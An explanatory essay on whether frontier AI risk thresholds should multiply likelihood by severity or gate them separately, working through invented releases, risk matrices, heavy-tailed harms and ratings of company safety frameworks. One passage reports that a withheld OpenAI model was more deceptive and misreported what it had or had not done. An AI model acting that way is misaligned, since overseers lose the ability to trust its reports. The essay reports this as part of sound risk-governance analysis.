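# Should frontier AI risk thresholds multiply likelihood and severity or gate them separately?

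## What a risk threshold decides, and three releases to test the rules on

A risk threshold is a limit, stated in likelihood and severity of harm, on the danger that an organisation or regulator will accept from an activity. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long used such limits. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, have promised to set thresholds for their own systems. Applying a threshold to a model means judging how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how well the model's safeguards prevent it, then combining those judgements into one decision. There are several rules for combining them, but the industry has not agreed on one, and different rules can give different decisions on the same facts.

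### Train, use or release

A developer faces the decision at three points: whether to train a model (or continue training it), whether to let its own staff and automated systems use it, and whether to offer it to outsiders. The answer can be no, but is more often yes with conditions. A company can open a model to everyone through its own servers, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), after which it cannot take the model back. It can also limit access to customers it chooses. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

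OpenAI went through most of this in late summer 2026 with a model named Astra. The company's safety framework, a published policy on when severe risks require safeguards or a halt, includes a "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. On 7 August, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Astra reaching that level. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra did reach it because, given suitable tools and access, the model could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with little need for human direction along the way.

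The finding triggered a list of duties but did not stop the release. OpenAI isolated its internal work on the model more strictly, encrypted the saved copies, monitored the model's full activity, and introduced an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) that could block internal use. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra broadly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch gives a capability level, a description of the safeguards and many test results, but no estimate of how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster or how many people such a disaster would hurt.

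Less than four weeks later, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell people about some of the things it had or had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when the task gets hard. Both decisions may well have been right, but an outsider could not use the overview to reproduce the decision to release the earlier model, which had a Critical capability, because the overview has no rule for weighing that capability against the safeguards.

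Holding a model back doesn't settle the matter either, since the developer can still use it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release, even though the most advanced systems often run inside the company first.

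### The terms, with a swimming pool

Suppose a family on a street with small children has a garden swimming pool. The *likelihood* is the chance that a child drowns in it in a given year, say 1 in 10,000. (Risk managers, unlike statisticians, use "likelihood" and "probability" interchangeably.) The *severity* is how bad the outcome would be, here one death. *Risk* combines likelihood and severity.

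A locked fence is a *safeguard*, or mitigation, which is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. If the fence prevents nine in ten drownings, the likelihood falls to 1 in 100,000, and the risk that remains is the *residual risk*. If a child could already drown in a pond at the end of the street, the pool's *marginal risk* is only the risk it adds to that existing danger. The family can therefore make its pool look safer by choosing a more dangerous street for the comparison.

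AI developers have the same freedom. In 2025 Anthropic compared risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, while Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, could not already produce. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belonged, describes both practices. A fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while its rivals move ahead, but a moving one allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", where total risk grows because many models each add a little without crossing a threshold.

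The town council could regulate pools in two ways. It could require a fence around every pool deeper than half a metre, a rule an inspector could apply with only a measuring stick. This is like a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt, whatever the estimated likelihood of harm. Or the council could require the yearly chance of a drowning to stay below 1 in 50,000 and let the family choose how to achieve that, which would be a *risk threshold*. The family's pool breaks both rules without its fence and satisfies both with it. But a deep, unfenced pool in a locked cellar that no child ever enters breaks the depth rule and easily satisfies the drowning rule.

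The drowning rule covers what the council cares about, but an inspector can check only the depth rule. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, gives much the same explanation for the popularity of capability thresholds. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and they are more closely tied to risk than training compute is, which the Forum would use only as a first filter. The objection is that a capability is not itself a harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls model capabilities sources of risk. Whether harm follows also depends on who wants to do damage and how well the targets can defend themselves, and a test of the model alone measures neither.

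### What the companies promised in Seoul

A few developers had published safety frameworks by the end of 2023. The practice became widespread after sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. More had joined by February 2025, according to the publication page of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

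AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are voluntary, but they seem strict at first. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "intolerable". It will develop and deploy a model further only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below them, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

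A note at the end of the text lets a company define its thresholds by what a model can do, its estimated risk, its safeguards, the setting it will run in, or anything else that bears on the risk. This makes the promise looser than it sounds, because only estimates of risk involve likelihood and severity directly. A company could keep it with a list of dangerous abilities and no probabilities, or with a ceiling on expected deaths. Either way, the company would have to explain how it chose its thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. It would not have to combine likelihood, severity and safeguards in any particular way.

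Governments did not fill the gap. The day after the companies signed, 27 nations and the European Union set out to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to be discussed at the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the two capabilities they had agreed on so far: meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and the evasion of human oversight.

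At the 2025 French summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, brought AI developers together with people from aviation and nuclear power. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of the session, includes a table of threshold types, with a note that they have no universally accepted definition. Some participants argued that AI is too new, and too general in its uses, for numerical limits like those in aviation. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The participants did not settle how to measure against a threshold, how to make one harder to game, or what should happen when a model crosses it.

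Progress since then has been slow. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues found that the thresholds in use were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Laws have added their own definitions but have mostly left the method of assessment open. California's, for example, counts an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. The closest thing to a common procedure is one the Frontier Model Forum found among its members. The developer first checks whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. That judgement is supposed to "integrate" the capability assessments, the expected effectiveness of the safeguards and the resilience of society. The main difficulty is how to integrate them, and the Forum gives no formula for it.

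### Five rules for combining

What separates the available rules, more than anything else, is whether a good result in one place can make up for a bad result in another. Established risk management has room for such offsets. Ziosi and colleagues cite a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. For frontier AI they find it unsettled whether a single unacceptable risk should be enough to make a model unacceptable overall. The main candidates are these:

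- The *expected-harm product*. Multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its severity, add up the results, and compare the total (the expected harm) with a ceiling. A lower probability can always pay for a higher severity.
- A *score* or *matrix*. Rate likelihood and severity in categories, for instance from 1 to 5, and then multiply the ratings or look up the pair in a coloured grid.
- A *gate*. This is a condition that the model must meet on its own and that no good result elsewhere can offset. A capability threshold works as a gate when reaching it makes certain safeguards compulsory.
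- A *probability limit that tightens with severity*. Fix the highest probability allowed for harm of a stated severity or worse, and allow less as the harm gets worse.
- A *lexical ordering*. One consideration decides, and the others count only to break ties. A regulator could, say, compare two releases on the probability of human extinction, and look at expected deaths only if they came out equal.

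People who work on risk do not always distinguish between these. Ziosi and colleagues write that safety-critical industries express the extent of harm as "severity x likelihood". The multiplication sign seems to mean little more than that both matter, because in their examples the regulator names a severity and caps its probability without multiplying the two. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

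### Releases A, B and C

Three invented releases make the differences easier to see. No real model stands behind them, and the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Each release can go wrong in exactly one way:

| Release | Chance of the event in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 deaths |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 deaths |
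| C | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 deaths |

The expected harm comes out the same because each step up in severity meets an equal step down in probability:

$$\frac{1}{10}\times 100 \;=\; \frac{1}{1{,}000}\times 10{,}000 \;=\; \frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 1{,}000{,}000 \;=\; 10$$

We assume that the figures describe the risk remaining after safeguards and count only deaths beyond those that would have happened without the release. We also assume that the three models are equally useful and that everybody agrees on the numbers. The last assumption is the least realistic, especially for B, because a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is too small to measure by waiting to see how often the event happens.

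Suppose each model stays in use for ten years at the same annual odds, with each year independent of the others. The chance of at least one event is then about 65% for A, about 1% for C and about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, for B. After a decade, A would probably have caused a hundred or more deaths, leading to inquiries and lawsuits, while B would almost certainly have caused none. B's danger is *tail risk*, the risk from outcomes that are improbable and extremely severe. Ten years without an event would be very weak evidence that its annual odds were below 1 in 100,000.

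Suppose a regulator sets a limit: any event that would kill a million people or more may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in a million. Only B exceeds this limit, by a factor of ten. A and C cannot kill a million people under the assumptions, so the limit does not apply to them, however often A's accident happens. B's developer could comply by adding safeguards that cut the probability of the event to a tenth of its current level. B's expected harm would then be 1 death a year, while A could be released unchanged with an expected harm of 10 deaths a year.

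## Multiplying likelihood by severity

The expected-harm product reduces everything that could go wrong with a model to one average. If outcome *i* has probability *p* in a year and severity *s*, the expected harm *H* is

$$H=\sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

Severity often varies almost continuously, since an attack could kill 40 people or 41. If *S* stands for the year's total harm, the sum can also take the form of an area:

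$$H=\int_0^\infty P(S>s)\,ds$$

Expected harm is the area under a curve that shows, for every number of deaths, the chance that the year's toll will be higher. A regulator who sets a ceiling of 20 expected deaths a year limits that area but lets the developer choose the curve's shape, such as a high chance of few deaths or a low chance of many. Most of the arguments for and against multiplying likelihood by severity are about that freedom.

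### One unit for every harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert workshop at Oxford, proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and fixing in advance which safeguards each tier requires. It argues that developers' approaches are so different, and sometimes so incompatible, that it is hard to see the overall risk or how much each system contributes to it. Measuring harms in a common unit would help with both. Suppose a regulator counts one death as equivalent to $10 million in damage. A cyberattack that has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would cause $10 billion in damage then has an expected yearly harm of $100 million, or 10 deaths, the same as release A.

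Expected harms can also be added together. If A, B and C all go on the market, the expected total is 30 deaths a year, whether their accidents are independent or tend to happen together. Any new harm caused by the systems interacting has to be counted separately. Few other measures of risk can be added this simply, which matters because, as Caputo and colleagues point out, society is accepting risk from all the companies at once.

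Using a single unit also helps a government decide what to fund. Suppose $10 million would either halve the probability of A's accident, saving 5 expected lives a year, or cut the probability of B's catastrophe by 90%, saving 9. A government that can afford only one should choose the second. If it chooses the first because A's accident is more familiar, it saves 4 fewer expected lives a year. Multiplying also captures a safeguard's benefit whether it lowers likelihood or severity. A filter that halves the chance of B's catastrophe reduces its expected harm from 10 deaths a year to 5, as does a vaccine stockpile that halves the death toll, and using both reduces it to 2.5.

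Expected-utility theory underlies the practice of multiplying likelihood by severity. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few conditions will choose as if maximising the average of some measure of value, called utility. The most important condition, independence, requires someone who prefers X to Y to also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is. A regulator who violates independence can make a plan and then want to abandon it once the coin has landed, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

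This is good support for averaging but weaker support for a ceiling on expected deaths. Average utility and average deaths give the same ranking only if the millionth death is exactly as bad as the first. The theory also compares whole options, including their benefits, so it doesn't justify a fixed limit on harm. A model that speeds up cancer research could justify more expected deaths than one that writes advertisements. Caputo and colleagues want developers to consider benefits but think these are still too hard to measure for a reasonable comparison.

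Multiplying can also be defended without a theory of utility. Suppose each of the three releases exposes all 8 billion people equally. Each person's yearly chance of being killed is then 10 in 8 billion, or 1 in 800 million, under A, B or C. Someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer one release to another. A regulator who allows A and forbids B therefore needs a justification other than the safety of any individual.

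### The same average, different futures

Such justifications exist, but the product of likelihood and severity doesn't account for them. Any ceiling on expected deaths either allows all three releases, as 20 a year would, or forbids all three, as 5 a year would. A developer could even cut A's expected harm from 10 deaths a year to 1, add a feature with a 1 in 110,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, and report about the same total as before.

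For A, the average is a reasonable forecast, since its accident would happen about ten times in a century. No year will match B's average, because each year brings either no deaths or a million. An insurer with thousands of independent policies can plan on averages because good and bad luck roughly cancel out, but a society facing B's event can't, because it has no other risks to pool it with.

Defenders of multiplication can answer that the fault lies in using the number of deaths as the measure of severity. If a disaster that kills a million people also overwhelms hospitals and brings down governments, it is more than 10,000 times as severe as one that kills a hundred, and the scale should reflect that. If the regulator raises the number of deaths to the power 1.2 before multiplying, the scores become about 25 for A, 63 for C and 158 for B, so a ceiling of 100 would stop only B. Expected-utility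 theory allows this adjustment, but the decision now depends on the exponent, which no accident statistics can supply, and the score is no longer in a unit that the public can easily understand.

### Why a best estimate is usually too low

So far everybody has agreed on the probabilities. In practice analysts are unsure of them, and the product is very sensitive to how they summarise their doubt. Take an event that would kill a million people. The analysts give 90% credence (degree of belief) to a yearly probability of 1 in a million and 10% credence to 1 in 1,000. Their overall probability that the event happens is the weighted average:

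$$0.9\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}+0.1\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=0.0001009$$

The mean is about 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in a million, and they would probably report it if asked for a best estimate, since they are 90% sure it is right. Multiplied by a million deaths, the median gives an expected harm of 1 death a year and the mean gives 101. Under a ceiling of 10 deaths a year, the model passes easily if the median is used but exceeds the limit about tenfold if the mean is used.

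The analysts should use the mean, because it is the probability at which they should be willing to bet on the event. The lower figure leaves out the possibility that they are wrong, which here accounts for 99% of the expected harm. Averaging the orders of magnitude, as a panel of experts might naturally do, gives about 1 in 500,000, which is still about fifty times too low.

The gap between the mean and the median grows quickly with uncertainty. Suppose the analysts' credence follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1 in 100,000. If they are 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of 10 of that, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. If they are 90% sure only that it is within a factor of 100, the mean is about 50 times the median. So two teams with the same best estimate of likelihood can get very different products of likelihood and severity, and a regulator who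 collects only best estimates will not see the difference.

Even the correct figure of 101 deaths reflects both the risk and uncertainty about it, because the true rate is either 1 death a year or 1,000. Research that ruled out the higher probability would cut the expected harm by 99% without any change to the model, so multiplying gives a developer a reason to investigate. Waiting would help very little, because ten years without an event would lower the credence in the higher probability only from 10% to 9.9%.

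### When the tail carries the average

Uncertainty about severity can distort the average even more. A common model for it is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an event is worse than *s* falls as a power of *s*:

$$P(S>s)=\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad s\ge m$$

Here *S* is the toll of a single event, *m* is the smallest possible toll, and the exponent α (alpha) determines how fast the tail thins out. A low exponent means a heavy tail. For α above 1, integration gives the mean:

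$$E[S]=\int_m^\infty s\,\frac{\alpha m^{\alpha}}{s^{\alpha+1}}\,ds=\frac{\alpha m}{\alpha-1}$$

To find how much of the mean comes from the worst fraction *q* of events, start the same integral at the severity that only that fraction exceeds, which is *m* times *q* to the power −1/α. Dividing the result by the mean leaves

$$\text{share of the mean}=q^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

With α = 1.1, the worst 1% of events (*q* = 0.01) account for 0.01 to the power 0.091, or about 66%, of the expected harm. The worst one in a million still account for 28%. With α = 3, the worst 1% would account for less than 5%.

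Suppose the smallest event kills 10 people and α is 1.1. Half of all events kill fewer than 19 people, but the mean is 110 deaths. A safety team that has studied 50 incidents will probably have seen no event from the worst 1%, so the average it calculates will be far below the true one. Its estimate will look stable until the first very large event.

At α = 1 or below, the mean is infinite. From release A to C to B, deaths rise a hundredfold at each step and probability falls a hundredfold, as in a Pareto tail with an exponent α of exactly 1. A single model that could cause all three events would have an expected harm of 30 deaths a year. Adding a 1 in 10 million chance of 100 million deaths brings it to 40, and each further step adds another 10. If severity has no upper limit, the expected harm is therefore infinite. With an exponent below 1, each step adds more than the one before.

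### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman thought it would be a mistake to dismiss infinite means as a mathematical curiosity, even though real death tolls have a limit. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that heavy tails do not have to be assumed, because they follow from learning about a risk from limited data.

His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Future consumption, after climate damage, is uncertain. If its logarithm followed a bell curve with a known spread, huge losses would be so improbable that they would hardly affect the average. But people have to infer the spread from a finite number of observations, so they must average over many bell curves, some narrow and some wide. The wide ones account for most of the probability far from the centre. The resulting mixture is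 a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls only as a power, like a Pareto tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but never as thin as a bell curve's.

The other half of the argument is about value. An extra loaf of bread matters more to a starving person than to a rich one, and in the utility function that Weitzman used, its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The amount of consumption that people today should give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is then

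$$E[M]=\beta\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\eta y}f(y)\,dy$$

where *y* is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, *f* its probability density, η (eta) the degree of risk aversion, and β (beta) a discount for time. As *y* falls towards minus infinity, the exponential term grows faster than the power-law probability shrinks, so the integral is infinite.

To avoid relying on an infinite result, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption based on the value that society places on its own survival. With η = 2, the minimum is 1% of today's level if survival is worth 100 times a person's consumption, and 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times. Under the *dismal theorem*, the answer grows without limit as this value rises, however much data people have collected. A cost-benefit analysis then depends mainly on the value of survival, which nobody knows how to set.

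The climate economist William Nordhaus objected that the result requires special assumptions. If the value of extra consumption (its marginal utility) grew without limit as consumption neared zero, society should pay any price to reduce even a tiny chance of a deadly asteroid impact, and it doesn't. The economist Robert Pindyck argued that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. If it is limited, the infinity disappears, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one.

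Weitzman responded directly to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), but his original article already had an answer to this kind of objection. According to the article, capping utility or cutting off the tail removes the infinity but leaves a large finite number that depends on where the cap is. Only solid prior knowledge that limits the total damage solves the problem. When he, Nordhaus and Pindyck debated the theorem in a symposium, Weitzman (2011) described himself as "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" behind his approach.

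The critics are right about the infinity, and the theorem does not show that expected deaths from anything are infinite. But Weitzman's point about caps still holds, and it applies to deaths as well as to utility. If deaths per event follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.9 and a minimum of 10, the mean toll is about 230 when the worst possible event kills a million people and about 690 when it kills all 8 billion. Only about 1 in 30,000 events would kill more than a million, so no record of past incidents could show which cap is right, yet using the higher cap triples the product of likelihood and severity.

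### Vast harms with tiny probabilities

The opposite complaint is that multiplying gives too much weight to very unlikely catastrophes. Suppose somebody suggests that release A has a 1 in a billion yearly chance of killing everyone. That adds 8 expected deaths a year and nearly doubles A's score. If extinction also counts as the loss of 10 million billion future lives, then even a 1 in a trillion yearly chance of it adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, and the accident that A will probably cause within the decade hardly affects the score. No test can distinguish 1 in a trillion from 1 in a quadrillion, so the decision would depend on who tells the most extreme story. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

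One reply is to cap how bad any outcome can count as being. If the cap is 8 billion deaths, a 1 in a trillion chance of extinction adds only 0.008 expected deaths a year. A hard cap treats everything beyond it as equally bad. A smooth cap avoids the sudden cutoff but makes each additional death count for less than the one before. On one simple curve, with its halfway point at a billion deaths, killing all 8 billion people is less than twice as bad as killing one billion. That is hard to accept, and it is the opposite of the repair that separated B from A, which made each additional death count for more.

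Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day. But whether this cutoff excludes B's catastrophe depends on the period assessed, because the probability is below 1 in 10,000 over one year and about equal to it over ten. A lower cutoff of 1 in a million a year would include the catastrophe, but if B's developer divided it into twenty scenarios with a probability of 1 in 2 million each, all twenty would fall below the cutoff and B's expected harm would drop from 10 deaths to zero. A workable cutoff would need rules about which scenarios to group together and over what period.

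Weitzman rejected the idea behind cutoffs. In his model, the vaguer a tiny probability of disaster is, the stronger the reason not to ignore it, because the vagueness makes the tail of the distribution heavier. This argument is persuasive when a known mechanism connects the activity to the disaster, as with carbon dioxide and temperature, but much less so when somebody made up the probability. The formula does not distinguish between these two kinds of probability, so the regulator has to decide separately which scenarios to include in the sum.

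### Who states a tolerance as a product

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every developer set a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. In the long term, it recommends expressing this tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. A developer that wanted to concentrate on coding could then allot more of its permitted risk to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. Until full quantification is possible, the framework allows a tolerance to be stated as the probability of a described scenario, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

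A revised version of the paper describes the preferred form as "probability times severity per unit of time". But the example Campos and colleagues give there, "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year", limits the probability of a given amount of damage and does not multiply the two. The first version has a similar example with invented numbers, in which security measures keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

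The difference can change a decision. Multiplying 1% by $500 million gives $5 million a year. A model with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing $5 billion in damage meets the probability limit, because the chance of reaching $500 million is only 0.5%. Its expected harm is $25 million, five times the product. The reverse cannot happen. By a result called Markov's inequality, the probability of reaching a given level of harm is never more than the expected harm divided by that level:

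$$P(S\ge s)\le\frac{H}{s}$$

A model with an expected harm below $5 million therefore has less than a 1% chance of causing at least $500 million in damage. But a model can meet that probability limit and still have an expected harm above $5 million, because the limit doesn't cap how far the damage can exceed $500 million.

Caputo and colleagues, who include several of the same authors, are similarly loose. They define tiers by expected harm but suggest "X% chance of Y harm" as the format. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. For a single limit on likelihood times severity to give those results, the serious harm would have to be between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. That is a very small difference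 when the harms of concern include millions of deaths, so the illustration makes more sense as a separate probability limit for each harm.

This ambiguity carries over into the most detailed public rating of company policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, since revised), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria that they derived from Campos and colleagues' paper. The raters all worked at SaferAI, which produced that paper and had also helped one of the twelve developers, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. One of two researchers first scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The rating gives equal weight to identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk.

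Three of the criteria concern how a company defines its risk tolerance. The first requires at least a description in words for each type of risk, the second requires probabilities, and the third requires a fully quantitative tolerance "as a product of severity and probability".

| Company | Overall | Tolerance described | With probabilities | As a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
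| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Meta scored highest on description because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI gave a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. The few marks given for probabilities were generous. OpenAI got 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, although it didn't say what probability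 of such harm it would accept. Meta got the same for hoping that ways of quantifying risk would improve. NVIDIA does define risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but it uses the result to score risks and sets no quantitative ceiling.

The zeros in the last column are good evidence that no company had published a ceiling on expected harm in the versions assessed. Anthropic's version dated from May 2025 and was replaced in February 2026. The zeros are weaker evidence of bad risk management, because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and gave no credit for internal estimates. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, so a company that announced a tolerance of a million expected deaths a year would satisfy the wording of the third criterion. That criterion has little effect on the totals because it makes up about 2.3% of the overall score.

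Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for wanting an explicit risk tolerance. Without one, a company sets its acceptable risk implicitly, through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it. A published figure also lets people see when a company later relaxes its standards. Both are good reasons to publish a number, but they support a probability limit just as well as a product of likelihood and severity. The scoring doesn't clearly separate the two either. A developer that adopted Campos and colleagues' own example, with real figures for X and Y, could reasonably expect full marks for a product without having multiplied likelihood by severity.

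## Scores and matrices: multiplying categories instead of numbers

An organisation that can't put a number on a probability can still sort it into a category. A *risk matrix* is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The assessor picks a band on each side, finds the cell where they meet, and acts on its colour. Green might mean that ordinary controls are enough, yellow that the risk needs monitoring, and red that it needs immediate action. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) reports that such grids are common in highway construction, drinking-water safety and hospitals. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also accepts them, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

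Somebody has to colour the cells before anyone can use the grid. One method is to number the bands, multiply the numbers, and colour each cell by its score. For example, a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 3 give a score of 12. The other method is to decide for each cell what should happen to a risk of that kind. The two methods can produce identical grids, but the first relies on arithmetic that has no good justification.

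### A, B and C on a five-by-five grid

Suppose a company uses these bands, and puts any value on a boundary into the higher one:

| Rank | Chance in a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| 5 | 1 in 10 or more | 1 million or more |

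Release A (a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths) scores 5 × 1 = 5. Release B (a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths) scores 1 × 5 = 5. Release C (a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths) scores 3 × 3 = 9. All three have an expected harm of 10 deaths a year, yet a company that stops every release scoring above 8 would stop C and release the other two.

The fault lies in multiplying the ranks. Each band starts at ten times the value of the one before, so the ranks count powers of ten, as logarithms do. The logarithm of a product is a sum:

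$$\log(p\,s)=\log p+\log s$$

To follow expected harm, the company should therefore *add* the ranks, which gives A, B and C a score of 6 each. If it multiplies them, the five pairs of ranks that add up to 6 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, so risks in the middle of the grid look worse than those at the corners. Multiplying would also work if the company relabelled the bands 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, because the same three models would then each score 16.

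The product can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. If C's developer adds safeguards that cut the chance of its event to 1 in 10,000, C's expected harm falls to 1 death a year, a tenth of A's or B's, but its score falls only to 6, still higher than theirs.

### Cox's critique

Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique of matrices, applies to grids coloured by judgement as well as to scores. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%), partly because very different risks share a cell. B's cell in the grid above also includes a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people, or 400,000 expected deaths a year.

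Reversed rankings are also hard to avoid, because each cell covers a range of likelihoods and severities. Suppose two neighbouring cells both have a likelihood rank of 3, but one has a severity rank of 3 and the other 4. A risk near the top of the lower cell can have an expected harm of almost 1,000 deaths a year (just under 1 in 100, just under 100,000 deaths), while one at the bottom of the higher cell can have an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a case from Cox in which an American military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

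Cox also worked out when a matrix's ranking can agree with a quantitative one, a result that Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for non-specialists. Suppose a designer asks only that every red risk have a higher expected harm than every green one. Then a red cell can't share an edge with a green cell, because risks on either side of the edge can have almost the same expected harm, or the green one can even have more. A cell in the lowest likelihood band also can't be red if that band reaches down to zero, because the cell would include risks with almost no expected harm. B is in that band, so a designer who follows expected harm can never colour B's cell red, however many people the event would kill.

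The most damaging result concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Let both run from 0 to 1, and cut each scale at 0.5 to make a two-by-two grid. Low likelihood with low severity is a low risk, high with high is a high risk, and the two mixed cells are medium. Now suppose that all the hazards an agency faces lie on the line

$$\text{likelihood}=0.75-\text{severity}$$

A hazard with severity *s* then has an expected harm of *s*(0.75 − *s*). Between severities of 0.25 and 0.5, likelihood and severity are both rated low, and the expected harm is between 0.125 and 0.141. Elsewhere on the line, one of the two is rated high, the overall rating is medium, and the expected harm is below 0.125. Every "medium" risk is therefore smaller than every "low" one, and an agency that dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than if it chose at random.

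Likelihood and severity are negatively correlated in A, B and C by design, but this pattern is also common in practice. Vatanpour and her co-authors point out that it should often occur because decades of risk management have made the most serious hazards rare.

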